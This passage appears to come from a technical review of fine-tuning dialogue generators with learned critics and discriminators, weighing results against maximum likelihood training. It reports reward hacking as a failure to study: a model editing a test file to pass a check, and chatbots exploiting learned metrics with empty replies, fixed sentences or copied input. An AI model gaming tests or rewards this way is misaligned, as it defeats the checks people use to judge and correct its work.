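| | Relevance critic (Lu and colleagues) | Three-way critic (Cai and colleagues) | Discriminator (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negatives | Human responses swapped between personas | One machine-written and one random human response per query | The generator's own responses |
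| Inputs | Persona and response | Query and three responses | Two preceding turns and response |
| Reference needed to compute the reward | No | Yes | No, only to train the critic |
| During reinforcement learning | Frozen | Trained beforehand, updating optional | Updated five times per generator update |
| What earns a high reward | A response that matches the persona | A response that competes well with the human one | A response that seems human |
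| What it can miss | Bad grammar, false statements, a poor fit with earlier turns | Good replies that seem machine-written, false statements | Good replies that seem machine-written, false statements |

### How well the two dialogue systems worked

Li and colleagues showed three judges 200 pairs of responses, one from REGS and one from the mutual-information system of 2015, which reranks the output of a generator trained by maximum likelihood. The judges preferred REGS in 62% of cases and the older system in 18%, and rated the rest as ties. In three-turn simulated conversations, they preferred REGS by 72% to 10%. The human comparison didn't include a maximum-likelihood generator without reranking.

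In one example, when asked "how long have you had this falling sickness?", the generator trained by maximum likelihood replied that it wasn't a doctor, while REGS replied, "A few months, I guess."

Li and colleagues compared REGS with plain maximum likelihood using a separate classifier trained to detect machine responses. The table shows how often each system fooled this classifier, where 50% would mean the system's responses were indistinguishable from human ones. The last column shows how accurately a classifier could tell the system's responses from random human utterances.

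| System | Fooled the classifier | Distinguished from random utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, beam search | 3.7% | 94.2% |
| Maximum likelihood, most probable token at each step | 4.9% | 94.5% |
| Maximum likelihood, random sampling | 37.2% | 67.9% |
| Mutual-information reranking | 7.3% | 95.3% |
| Discriminator, one reward per response | 8.0% | 94.5% |
| Discriminator, REGS | 9.8% | 95.2% |

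REGS fooled the classifier twice as often as the better non-random maximum likelihood system, but the classifier still caught more than 90% of REGS's responses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test also favours the discriminator-trained systems, because their training reward is so similar to it. Random sampling's rate came closest to 50%, even though its responses were sometimes incoherent or irrelevant. Fooling a classifier is therefore weak evidence of quality, and the human judgements count for more.

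Cai and colleagues tested their system on Chinese social media posts. Three annotators rated responses to 300 queries from 1 to 5, where 3 meant valid but uninformative. The version trained with the critic averaged 2.747, significantly better than both a version trained by maximum likelihood without the critic (2.612) and a system that rewrote the whole retrieved response (2.581).

However, the difference of 0.135 can't be credited to the critic alone. The version without the critic trains both tasks in one network and passes hidden states between the generators instead of an actual skeleton. It was also worse at choosing which words to keep, with an accuracy of 60% compared with 76%. The results table doesn't include the two-step system before reinforcement learning, which would have isolated the critic's contribution.

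Both methods depend on the generator sampling something worth rewarding. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Training for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) made good samples more likely by starting from the human response. A program can sample a token by adding random noise to every token's log-probability and picking the token with the largest sum. The method works out noise that would have led a generator trained by maximum likelihood to write the human response, then runs the current generator with the same noise. If the two generators were identical, this would reproduce the human response. As the current generator changes, it produces a variation, which the discriminator scores.

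They report better results on DailyDialog than with ordinary discriminator training, in both automatic and human evaluation. But the added components slow training. One pass through the data took 84 seconds for a standard generator without a discriminator, 912 for REGS and 1,215 for REGS with the new sampling.

### The return of adversarial critics

Since late 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to large language models, often with a stronger model's answers in place of human ones. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call their method generative adversarial distillation, or GAD. A small "student" model learns from about 200,000 responses by GPT-5-Chat, the "teacher". The critic starts as a copy of the student with an added output for a score S. For each prompt, training raises the teacher's score above the student's by minimising

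−log σ[S(teacher's response) − S(student's response)],

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The student's reward is S for its own response, so the teacher's response is needed only to train the critic. Both models first train for one pass through the data, the student by maximum likelihood on the teacher's responses. They then train against each other for two more passes.

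GPT-4o scored the results, with 50 meaning they were as good as its own reference answers. On held-out prompts, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after maximum likelihood alone and 52.1 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. On the Dolly test set, which came from a different source, maximum likelihood lowered the score from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4. In human comparisons of three student models, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time in almost every case.

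The size of the advantage is less certain. For each model, Ye and colleagues chose the version with the best GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable response length, which may have inflated the results. The GAD responses were also longer, averaging 439 tokens for the 14B student compared with 319 after maximum likelihood, and length may have influenced the judge. In a later comparison with three other judge models and two students, GAD's average lead over maximum likelihood ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points.

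Ye and colleagues also tested a frozen critic. They trained a student by maximum likelihood, trained a critic on its responses for two passes and then froze the critic. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student began writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. When the critic kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps. This fits the formula for D, because a frozen critic still measures how the teacher differed from an earlier student, so it can't lower the score of a habit the student developed later.

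Continuous updating has its own difficulty, because the critic may forget old mistakes once the student stops making them. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, who made the later comparison, therefore take half of the critic's training pairs from recent steps. They prove that the ideal score for this kind of pairwise training is

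S(r) = log[teacher's probability of r / negatives' probability of r] + a constant for the prompt,

so changing the mix of negatives changes the reward. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal score of A exceeds that of B by log 16, or 2.77. If students in recent steps gave each answer half the time, and half of the negatives come from those steps, the difference shrinks to 2.01. A is still ahead, but a temporary swing in the student's behaviour now affects the reward less.

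This change raised average scores by a further 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD. With it, the critic's accuracy on the student's new responses fell below 50% only once during training, compared with six times without it. GAD's critic was right 89% of the time on average. In theory, training ends when the critic can only guess, so it stopped well short of making the student indistinguishable from its teacher.

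A student that is too small to match its teacher also has to leave something out. Averaged over the student's own samples, the log-ratio reward equals −KL(student ‖ teacher), and this direction of the KL divergence favours a narrow generator over a broad one. In a toy experiment, Ye and colleagues gave the teacher distribution several peaks and the student only one. Maximum likelihood spread the student across all the outputs, while GAD concentrated it on a peak it could reach. So an updated critic discourages the overuse of a response, but it doesn't guarantee that a limited generator will cover everything the teacher does.

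### Bringing the reference back into the reward

RARO, introduced in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), returns to comparing the generated answer with the reference. It is designed to teach reasoning from example answers when no program can check the results. One language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and writes an answer. The critic reads the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. In the mathematics experiments, the critic earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie.

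On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, removing the side-by-side comparison lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 36.9%. According to Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, a critic that sees one answer at a time ends up guessing as the policy improves, which makes the reward very noisy. Removing only the tie option lowered accuracy to 38.6%. The tie option helps with the one-to-many problem because it lets the critic reward an answer that differs from the expert's but is just as good. In mathematics, the comparison probably also helps because the critic can check whether the two final answers agree.

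The table compares RARO with maximum likelihood on the same expert answers and with reinforcement learning from an exact checker.

| Task | Maximum likelihood | RARO | Exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown number puzzles, 1.5B model | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7B model | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the human original, 7B model | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

The mathematics results probably overstate what a critic would add in dialogue. The expert data contain final answers without reasoning, so maximum likelihood teaches the model to answer directly, while RARO lets it work out a solution first. On DeepMath, maximum likelihood left the 7B model slightly below its starting accuracy of 44.2%. The poetry task is closer to chit-chat, but its rewards oscillated during training, and GPT-5 judged the results.

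RARO's critic also had to be trained on a store of old answers. Without it, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, and accuracy fell to 35.4%.

The derivation behind RARO connects adversarial critics with maximum likelihood. It starts from the optimum under a KL penalty, P* ∝ P₀ × exp(R/β), and asks which reward would make the expert's answers most probable under P*. The logarithm of P* is

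log P*(r | c) = log P₀(r | c) + R(r)/β − log Σ P₀(r′ | c) exp(R(r′)/β),

where the sum runs over all possible responses r′. To raise this for the expert's answer, the reward's parameters have to move in the direction

(1/β) × [∇R(expert's answer) − average of ∇R over answers drawn from P*].

Training should raise the reward of expert answers and lower the reward of the policy's own answers, which is what a discriminator learns to do. In this derivation, adversarial training indirectly maximises the likelihood of the reference. RARO departs from the derivation by using a side-by-side critic to improve stability. A relevance critic has no such derivation, because it never trains on the generator's responses.

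### Seeming human and being right

A critic that rewards human-like text may learn little about whether the text is correct. Damani and colleagues multiply the two judgements together:

reward = (1 if the output passes a test, otherwise 0) × D

When a 7B model repaired faulty programs, training with D alone produced small, human-like edits but didn't improve accuracy. Training with the tests alone improved accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs. Training with the product of the two raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as the human ones. Damani and colleagues suggest that the style of an edit is visible in the examples, while its correctness is only implicit. The same could happen in dialogue if tone or length separates human replies from generated ones more easily than relevance does.

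In story generation, a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on story length, and the length of the generated stories swung up and down during training. Giving the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier. A relevance critic is less likely to rely on length, because the same response can appear in both a matching pair and a mismatched one.

The discriminator did reduce the use of an overused trick. In one task, a model could pass the test by editing the test file instead of solving an arithmetic puzzle. With the test as the only reward, the model cheated in more than 96% of outputs, even with a KL penalty. With the product as the reward, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, even though a tenth of the example solutions also contained the cheat. Damani and colleagues think that once cheating became common, the discriminator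 learned to treat it as a sign of machine output.

For chit-chat, a relevance critic could supply the yes-or-no factor in this product and a discriminator could supply D. A response would then have to fit the persona and seem human, and overused replies would score lower. Damani and colleagues didn't try this, and a relevance critic that is wrong a quarter of the time would be a much less reliable check than a suite of software tests.

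## Does fine-tuning with a critic beat maximum likelihood in experiments?

Generators fine-tuned with a critic usually score higher than those trained only by maximum likelihood, though mostly by modest margins, and human judges often prefer their responses. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the critic, because many experiments change several things at once or measure success with a model very similar to the critic.

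### The partner-persona system before and after

Lu and colleagues tested their system after maximum likelihood training and after reinforcement learning. The table gives the 2022 results, averaged over three runs, for PersonaChat's original and rewritten personas. It also gives results for a single generator that reads the user's real persona instead of a guess.

| Personas | System | Perplexity | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
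|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Single generator, real user persona | 14.00 | 0.81 | 17.52 |
| Original | Partner-persona system, maximum likelihood only | 13.91 | 0.81 | 17.40 |
| Original | Partner-persona system, with reinforcement learning | 13.05 | 1.09 | 18.11 |
| Rewritten | Single generator, real user persona | 14.17 | 0.66 | 16.64 |
| Rewritten | Partner-persona system, maximum likelihood only | 13.88 | 0.66 | 17.01 |
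| Rewritten | Partner-persona system, with reinforcement learning | 13.85 | 0.74 | 17.47 |

On the original personas, reinforcement learning improved all three measures. The fall in perplexity means that the system gave each token of the reference about 7% more probability on average. On the rewritten personas, BLEU and ROUGE-L rose by less, and perplexity changed by only 0.03. Lu and colleagues don't say how much the three runs differed, so that change may well be noise. BLEU rose from 0.81 to 1.09, but on what appears to be a 100-point scale, both scores mean that the responses shared very little wording with the reference.

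It is a little surprising that these measures improved at all, because they depend on the reference, which is not an input to the critic. If training with the critic had mainly led the generators to produce good responses that differ from the reference, perplexity should have stayed the same or risen.

Two features of the training might explain the result. Reinforcement learning was the first stage that trained the response generator on generated personas, so the generator may simply have adapted to them. Early stopping on validation loss probably also favoured versions that fit the references well.

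They also tried reinforcement learning on one generator at a time, with the other frozen. These results are for the original personas:

| Generators trained by reinforcement learning | Perplexity | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.91 | 0.81 | 17.40 |
| Persona generator only | 13.80 | 0.83 | 17.42 |
| Response generator only | 13.17 | 0.84 | 17.36 |
| Both | 13.05 | 1.09 | 18.11 |

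Training the response generator alone produced 0.74 of the 0.86-point fall in perplexity, which fits the idea that it was adapting to generated personas. BLEU and ROUGE-L hardly changed unless both generators were trained. Perhaps the two adapted to each other, with the persona generator producing traits that the response generator could use.

The 2021 version of the system, built on GPT-2, doesn't show the same pattern. Lu and colleagues report that perplexity fell from 17.39 to 17.16 when both generators trained, and further, to 16.87, when only the response generator did. ROUGE rose by 0.08 when both trained. METEOR, an overlap measure that also accepts synonyms, rose more clearly, from 24.8 to 26.4.

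Only the 2021 paper has figures on whether the critic made this system's responses more varied. Distinct-2, a measure of varied wording, rose from 0.154 to 0.173 on the test data and from 0.149 to 0.159 on the validation data. These gains are small, and the paper doesn't report response length, which affects Distinct-n. The 2022 paper gives Distinct-n only for the generated personas.

### What the human judges compared

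For the 2022 system, Lu and colleagues asked three annotators with degrees related to English linguistics to compare pairs of responses in 200 test cases. The annotators preferred the final system to the single generator with the real user persona on all four criteria:

| Criterion | Preferred the final system, 2022 | Preferred the final system, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate to the conversation | 58% | 80% |
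| Informative | 59% | 69% |
| Engaging | 60% | 78% |
| Human-like | 58% | 76% |

The 2021 study used only 70 test cases and the GPT-2 version of both systems, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

Surprisingly, a generated persona did better than a real one. Lu and colleagues suggest that generated personas are more coherent, since real PersonaChat profiles are often loose collections of traits. But we can't tell from this comparison what reinforcement learning contributed, because the final system differs from its rival in having a second generator and reading generated personas, as well as in being trained with the critic. It already matched the rival on the automatic measures before reinforcement learning, so the judges might have preferred it even then, but they never compared the final system with that earlier version.

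The evidence is also a little weaker than the reported significance level (p < 0.001) suggests. A 58% preference reaches that level if all 600 answers are treated as independent, but three annotators judged each pair of responses, and their answers about the same pair aren't independent. With 200 independent answers, one per pair, the same percentage would give a p-value of about 0.03.

### Could more ordinary training have done the same?

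Lu and colleagues do not report two useful controls. The more obvious one is additional maximum likelihood training. The first generator could write personas for the training data, and the second could continue learning the human responses with those personas as input, at the same low learning rate. If perplexity fell just as far, the critic would not be needed to explain that gain. The other control would keep the reinforcement learning but shuffle the critic's verdicts at random.

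Sodhi and colleagues did control for extra training. They fine-tuned an 82-million-parameter generator on only its rewarded responses (those close in meaning to the reference) and compared it with a control fine-tuned on all the generator's responses. They also tested a decision transformer, which takes the reward as an extra input during training. At test time it always receives the high-reward input, so it can learn from bad responses without imitating them.

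The table shows how often each generator's responses earned the reward on three task-oriented dialogue datasets: ABCD (retail customer service), MultiWOZ (hotels, trains, restaurants and similar) and TaskMaster-3 (cinema tickets).

| Training | ABCD | MultiWOZ | TaskMaster-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 27.6% | 13.0% | 44.6% |
| Further training on all responses | 28.5% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
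| Further training on rewarded responses | 30.7% | 17.9% | 45.3% |
| Decision transformer | 32.1% | 17.1% | 46.0% |

On MultiWOZ, the control gained 3.3 points, compared with 4.9 from training on rewarded responses. On ABCD, the gains were 0.9 and 3.1 points. Extra training can therefore account for much of an apparent benefit from rewards, but here the rewards added to the gain on every dataset.

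People also rated the decision transformer's responses higher than those from maximum likelihood. On 100 examples scored from 1 to 3, similarity to the human response rose from 1.98 to 2.36, and relevance to the conversation rose from 2.62 to 2.85, although the reward had measured only similarity. Both differences were statistically significant. Relevance had little room to improve because maximum likelihood already scored close to the top of the scale.

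Judging generators on a single response might be unfair to maximum likelihood, which trains a generator to cover the full range of what people say. Sodhi and colleagues therefore also drew several responses from each generator and scored only the best one. The reward-trained generators still scored higher, so their advantage wasn't just due to the maximum likelihood generator ranking equally good responses lower.

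### CORAL and the problem of circular evaluation

CORAL is a closer test of a relevance critic, because its reward doesn't depend on the reference. Santra and colleagues fine-tuned the 365-million-parameter Blenderbot either by maximum likelihood or with CORAL. The table shows their results on DailyDialog with a BERT classifier as the critic. "Mixed sampling" means training used the generator's own responses as well as human ones.

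| Responses | BERT score | ESIM score | DEB | BLEU | Distinct-2 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.898 | – | 0.410 | 11.7 |
| Blenderbot, maximum likelihood | 0.831 | 0.874 | 0.962 | 0.117 | 0.147 | 29.8 |
| Blenderbot, CORAL on human responses | 0.881 | 0.856 | 0.978 | 0.125 | 0.186 | 21.2 |
| Blenderbot, CORAL with mixed sampling | 0.888 | 0.878 | 0.986 | 0.128 | 0.170 | 21.1 |

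CORAL with mixed sampling beat maximum likelihood in every column that measures quality. However, the BERT score comes from the same kind of classifier as the reward, trained for the same task on the same dataset. Santra and colleagues acknowledge that CORAL can optimise this metric directly. They also used the critic's score on validation data to decide when to stop training. A higher BERT score therefore mainly shows that the training worked as designed.

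The ESIM score is more informative because this version of CORAL didn't train on it. It rose only from 0.874 to 0.878. The score from DEB, the classifier trained on Reddit conversations, improved more clearly, but DEB also learned from random negatives and may share some of the critic's weaknesses.

Another reason for caution is that all three classifiers scored the human responses in the first row below the output of every Blenderbot version in the table, including the one trained without a critic. This would make sense if the classifiers gave higher scores to safe, obviously on-topic replies.

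Human raters ranked the responses differently. Three annotators scored each response from 0 to 2 on coherence and relevance. On both, human responses scored highest, followed by CORAL's and then those of the maximum likelihood Blenderbot. In one example, a shop assistant asks a customer with a faulty phone for the receipt. In the maximum likelihood reply, the customer doesn't have the receipt and asks the assistant for a name and phone number. In CORAL's reply, the customer has the receipt.

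This ranking supports CORAL, but the study covered only 15 conversations, so a few unusual ones could have changed the order. Santra and colleagues report no significance tests.

Results on the Ubuntu technical support dataset show a possible drawback. CORAL with mixed sampling raised the BERT score from 0.780 to 0.831 and the ESIM score from 0.824 to 0.923, but Distinct-2 fell from 0.382 to 0.205 and BLEU fell from 0.121 to 0.107. Human responses had a Distinct-2 of 0.523. Shorter responses tend to have higher Distinct-2 because they have less room to repeat phrases. The CORAL responses on Ubuntu were slightly shorter, so length can't explain the fall. On DailyDialog, where Distinct-2 rose, they were 29% shorter, which may explain some of the rise.

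The danger of relying on the rewarded metric is clearest for the small generators that Santra and colleagues trained from scratch. With ESIM as the critic, they compared training on human responses with mixed sampling:

| Measure | Human responses | Mixed sampling |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM score (the type of critic used as the reward) | 0.816 | 0.918 |
| BERT score | 0.591 | 0.537 |
| DEB | 0.823 | 0.857 |
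| BLEU | 0.091 | 0.047 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.271 | 0.140 |
| Average length | 10.2 | 4.8 |

The ESIM score rose substantially, but the responses became less than half as long and much more repetitive, and the other classifier gave them lower scores. DEB still scored them higher, so checking with one additional model may not expose the problem. When BERT was the critic, mixed sampling raised both the BERT and ESIM scores, although the responses again became shorter.

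Santra and colleagues avoided another source of inflated results by using a cleaned version of DailyDialog, because the original has some conversations in both its training and test data. A small ESIM-trained generator with mixed sampling scored a BLEU of 0.212 on the original version and 0.047 on the cleaned one. The training settings also differed somewhat, but a gap this large suggests that the generator had memorised test responses. Comparisons on the original split are therefore somewhat suspect, whichever training method comes out ahead.

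### Is it the weighting or the exploration?

A critic can improve a generator by changing how much each human response counts during training, or by rewarding new responses that the generator samples. Rewarding new responses is the main attraction of reinforcement learning, but in several experiments most of the gain came from reweighting the human responses.

In CORAL's experiments on DailyDialog, training only on human responses, weighted by the critic, raised the BERT score from 0.831 to 0.881. Adding the generator's own samples raised it by just another 0.007.

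Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, found a similar pattern on MultiWOZ. They started from MinTL, a system trained by maximum likelihood, and trained a reward model to rank dialogues by quality. They then used its rewards to weight the human responses, and later added a policy gradient on generated responses. Their combined score adds BLEU to the average of two percentages: how often the system offers a suitable place or service, and how often it answers all the user's requests.

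| Training | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (MinTL) | 97.8 |
| Human responses weighted by the learned reward | 106.3 |
| The same, plus policy gradient | 106.8 |

Weighting thus added 8.5 points and the policy gradient about half a point. With a second type of reward model, the policy gradient added only 0.1 points. This evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the reward model learned to reproduce rankings based on the same combined score. Still, finding a suitable hotel is a more concrete measure of success than a classifier's score.

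Weighting helped more when there was less data. With 10% of the training dialogues, the score rose from 87.9 to 99.1, and with 20% it rose from 88.5 to 99.8, gains of about 11 points each. This fits the idea that a reward model helps a generator make better use of limited data. But with only 5%, the gain shrank to 4.9 points, perhaps because the reward model also had too little data to learn from.

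Feng and colleagues replaced REINFORCE with a method that passes approximate gradients from the reward model back to the generator. They justify this partly with a toy problem in which a program must find the best of 30 options. Their method found the best option, while REINFORCE settled on a worse one. But the rewards all lie between 0.501 and 0.533. If REINFORCE had no baseline, it would strongly reinforce almost any option it sampled, so the test probably understates how well REINFORCE can perform.

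Sodhi and colleagues also had trouble with exploration. They trained a generator with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. On ABCD, 27.4% of its responses earned the reward, slightly fewer than with maximum likelihood and well below the 31.4% for a decision transformer. PPO beat maximum likelihood on the other two datasets, by 1.7 and 0.6 points. It was sensitive to the KL penalty. On ABCD, a weak penalty lowered the share of rewarded responses to 25.9%, a stronger one raised it to 27.9%, and a very strong one returned it to the maximum likelihood level. PPO also took four times as long per pass through the data as training on rewarded responses.

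New samples did help the decision transformer, a more stable method. In experiments by Sodhi and colleagues, a decision transformer that collected new responses after each pass overtook one trained on a fixed set by the fifth pass. PPO's disappointing results may therefore be due more to unstable training than to exploration being unhelpful. Both generators in this study were very small by current standards.

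### Choosing responses instead of training on verdicts

Developers can also leave the generator unchanged, have it produce several responses and use the critic to pick one. *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (Yi, Goel and colleagues, 2019) compared this with training the generator on the critic's scores.

The conversations came from the Alexa Prize, a competition for university chatbots. Annotators answered four yes-or-no questions about each of roughly 160,000 turns: whether the chatbot's response was comprehensible, on topic and interesting, and whether they would want to continue the conversation. Four classifiers learned to predict the answers, with limited accuracy. The on-topic classifier was right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "no".

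For training, Yi and colleagues added the four scores to the maximum likelihood objective. They fed the generator's word probabilities directly into the classifiers, so the gradient indicated which probabilities to change, unlike a REINFORCE verdict on a finished response. For selection, the generator proposed 15 responses, and a small model used the classifiers' scores to choose one. Human annotators rated 250 interactions on a scale from 1 to 5:

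| Method | Coherence | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.34 | 1.80 |
| Training with the scores | 2.36 | 1.87 |
| Selection with the scores | 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Both | 2.55 | 2.31 |

Training alone made almost no difference, selection clearly made the responses more engaging, and combining the two worked best. Selection also nearly doubled BLEU, from 5.9 to 11.6, but this gain is less meaningful because the selecting model had learned to rank responses with a higher BLEU higher.

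Even the best system scored only about halfway up the scale, and its references were other chatbots' responses, not human ones. Assuming the same ranking for modern generators would be risky. But the comparison raises the practical question of whether simply selecting among responses would have worked as well as training with a critic, which studies of such training often leave out. Selection leaves the generator unchanged, so it can't improve or damage it, and it requires extra computation for every reply.

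### Persona consistency in larger models

Recent work with much larger models still often starts with supervised training and then optimises a reward. In *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026), for example, a model first learns from examples to track a persona, then trains with PPO and a KL penalty for diverging from the supervised model. The rewards depend on the quality of the response, whether the model updates the persona correctly, and whether it asks for clarification when appropriate.

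Abdulhai and colleagues, who reward simulated patients, students and chat partners for staying in character, report that reinforcement learning reduced inconsistency by more than 55% and clearly outperformed supervised fine-tuning. However, a language model judged consistency both during training and in the final evaluation. They checked their consistency measures against human annotations, which makes the evaluation less circular, but a judge's ratings may match human ratings less well on conversations from a model trained to raise those ratings than on ordinary conversations.

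*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, tests reinforcement learning against a stronger alternative. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play characters from books. All the methods could use a detailed profile of about 2,000 tokens during training, but at test time the model received only a summary of about 100 tokens. For reinforcement learning, the study used its own version of the method from Abdulhai and colleagues.

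The new method is a form of self-distillation. One copy of the model reads the summary and writes a response. Another copy reads the full profile and computes probabilities for the next token at each position in that response. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. The model learns from its own responses, as in reinforcement learning, but it gets feedback on every token instead of one reward for the whole response.

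The table compares the methods on CharacterBench, a role-playing test scored from 1 to 5, and on consistency with the profile after 10 and 60 turns of conversation.

| Training | CharacterBench | Consistency, 10 turns | Consistency, 60 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.00 | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.39 | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| Self-distillation | 3.51 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

Reinforcement learning beat maximum likelihood on the same data, and its lead grew from 4 points to 14 as the conversations got longer. Self-distillation did better still, even on consistency with the profile, which is the kind of quality the reinforcement learning method directly rewards.

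Xu and colleagues developed the winning method, self-distillation, and ran the comparison themselves, and a language model scores the responses in CharacterBench. On a separate test with right and wrong answers about the character's knowledge and style, self-distillation led reinforcement learning by a modest 2.1 percentage points. Self-distillation also used a yes-or-no critic, GPT-5.1, to screen out responses that were badly out of character before the model learned from them. Replacing GPT-5.1 with a small classifier barely changed the CharacterBench score (3.48 instead of 3.51).

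The study also suggests that part of the advantage over maximum likelihood comes from training on the model's own responses, regardless of the source of feedback. Learning from a separate 72-billion-parameter model gave a CharacterBench score of 3.27, below both methods that trained on the model's own responses. The small gains from exploration in CORAL and on MultiWOZ may not conflict with this, because those experiments mostly scored one response at a time, with earlier turns taken from the dataset. In a 60-turn conversation, the model has to continue from its own earlier mistakes, which it never sees when it trains only on human dialogues.

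## What goes wrong when a generator optimises a learned critic?

Reinforcement learning trains a generator to produce text that its critic scores highly, including text that the critic scores highly by mistake. A critic can therefore agree well with human judges on ordinary responses and still be a poor reward. Generators have learned to exploit these mistakes by repeating the user's words, answering everyone with the same sentence, and even saying nothing. Researchers call this reward hacking or reward gaming.

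### A good judge and a bad reward

Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, trained a regression model called AutoJudge to predict how people would rate a chatbot's replies. They let five chatbots talk to themselves, starting from 100 Twitter conversations, and paid crowdworkers to rate the resulting 5,000 turns from 1 to 5. AutoJudge reads the conversation and the reply, without a reference response, and outputs a rating instead of a yes or no.

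AutoJudge's ratings of new conversations had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings. The correlation was still 0.54 for a chatbot whose conversations were not in the training data. Both are respectable, since the median correlation between two human judges was only 0.40.

Deriu and Cieliebak then tried to improve the chatbots with AutoJudge in two ways. First, they had each of the five chatbots propose a reply and let AutoJudge pick one. People rated the resulting conversations 3.47 on average, compared with 3.31 for the best single chatbot. Second, they trained one chatbot by policy gradient, with AutoJudge's rating as the reward. The return (the total reward for a conversation) rose from 21.74 to 37.41 over 80 episodes, but the conversations became incoherent. At the highest return, every reply was empty because the chatbot had learned to produce the end marker immediately.

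Deriu and Cieliebak blame AutoJudge's training data, which didn't include empty replies, constant repetition or one universal answer, so AutoJudge never learned to rate them badly. Adding artificial negative examples lowered its correlation with human ratings to 0.50 and made no difference to the reinforcement learning. They leave the reason open, but AutoJudge may have been unable to learn enough from the new examples, because the encoder that turned texts into vectors was frozen and training adjusted only the matrix that compared them.

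Choosing among candidates is safer than reinforcement learning because it can only select replies the generator already writes. If the generator writes a bad reply with probability P₀, the chance that picking the best of n samples returns that reply is at most n × P₀. With the 15 candidates that Yi and colleagues used, a reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 could rise to at most 15 in 10,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round of samples comes from a generator that earlier rewards have changed.

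### What Blenderbot learned to say

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) tested for this failure in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*. They trained the chatbot Blenderbot on three datasets, using the score from each of six automatic metrics as the reward. They ran each of the 18 combinations ten times, with 7,500 updates per run. They examined the run with the highest reward, so the results show how badly a metric can fail rather than how badly it usually does.

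In 13 combinations, Blenderbot converged on one fixed response or close variants of it. In three, it copied the conversation, sometimes changing "you" to "I". In the other two, it used a template, such as "I'm not sure if I'd like to" followed by words from the conversation.

Two of the metrics are similar to the critics compared earlier. The retrieval metric from the USR system was trained to distinguish the true response from random ones, which makes it the closest of the six to a relevance critic. ATT (adversarial Turing test) was trained to distinguish human responses from machine-written ones, so it is a selection critic. The table gives their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

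| Metric and dataset | Human responses | Blenderbot before training | Copying the conversation | What Blenderbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, DailyDialog | 0.928 | 0.440 | 0.998 | 0.998 (copying) |
| Retrieval, Empathetic Dialogues | 0.891 | 0.935 | 0.996 | 0.994 (copying) |
| Retrieval, PersonaChat | 0.927 | 0.847 | 0.925 | 0.977 (fixed response) |
| ATT, DailyDialog | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.435 (fixed response) |
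| ATT, Empathetic Dialogues | 0.120 | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.731 (fixed response) |
| ATT, PersonaChat | 0.0024 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.813 (fixed response) |

When trained with the retrieval metric as its reward on PersonaChat, Blenderbot learned a fixed response about loving music and gave it in 80% of the test conversations. In one, the other speaker had just mentioned drinking tea with honey while running museum tours, and the reply still scored 0.9997.

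The retrieval metric's correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.52 to 0.61, the best or second best of the six metrics on every dataset, but it still scored a copied line higher than a human response.

ATT never preferred copying to human responses, but on PersonaChat it gave a score of 0.813 to a string of exclamation marks, numbers and swear words. Its resistance to copying is also less impressive because it scored nearly everything close to zero on two of the datasets. These results are weak evidence about selection critics in general. ATT was already useless on PersonaChat before any generator was trained against it, with a correlation of −0.10 with human ratings. Deriu and colleagues also kept it fixed, whereas Li and colleagues' discriminators kept learning alongside the generator.

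### Copying can satisfy even an ideal critic

The critics' mistakes explain only part of this, because some of these tricks would also work on the ideal relevance critic, whose score depends on how much more common a response is in this context than in general.

Suppose that people repeat the other speaker's exact words once in 10,000 turns, and that a certain sentence otherwise occurs as a response once in ten million turns. The sentence is then 1,000 times as common after itself as elsewhere, so an ideal critic trained on balanced pairs would score the copy 0.999. These numbers are invented, but any long sentence is so rare as a response that even a little human repetition gives copying a high relevance score. For Lu and colleagues' critic, which reads a persona instead of a conversation, the equivalent would be reciting the persona.

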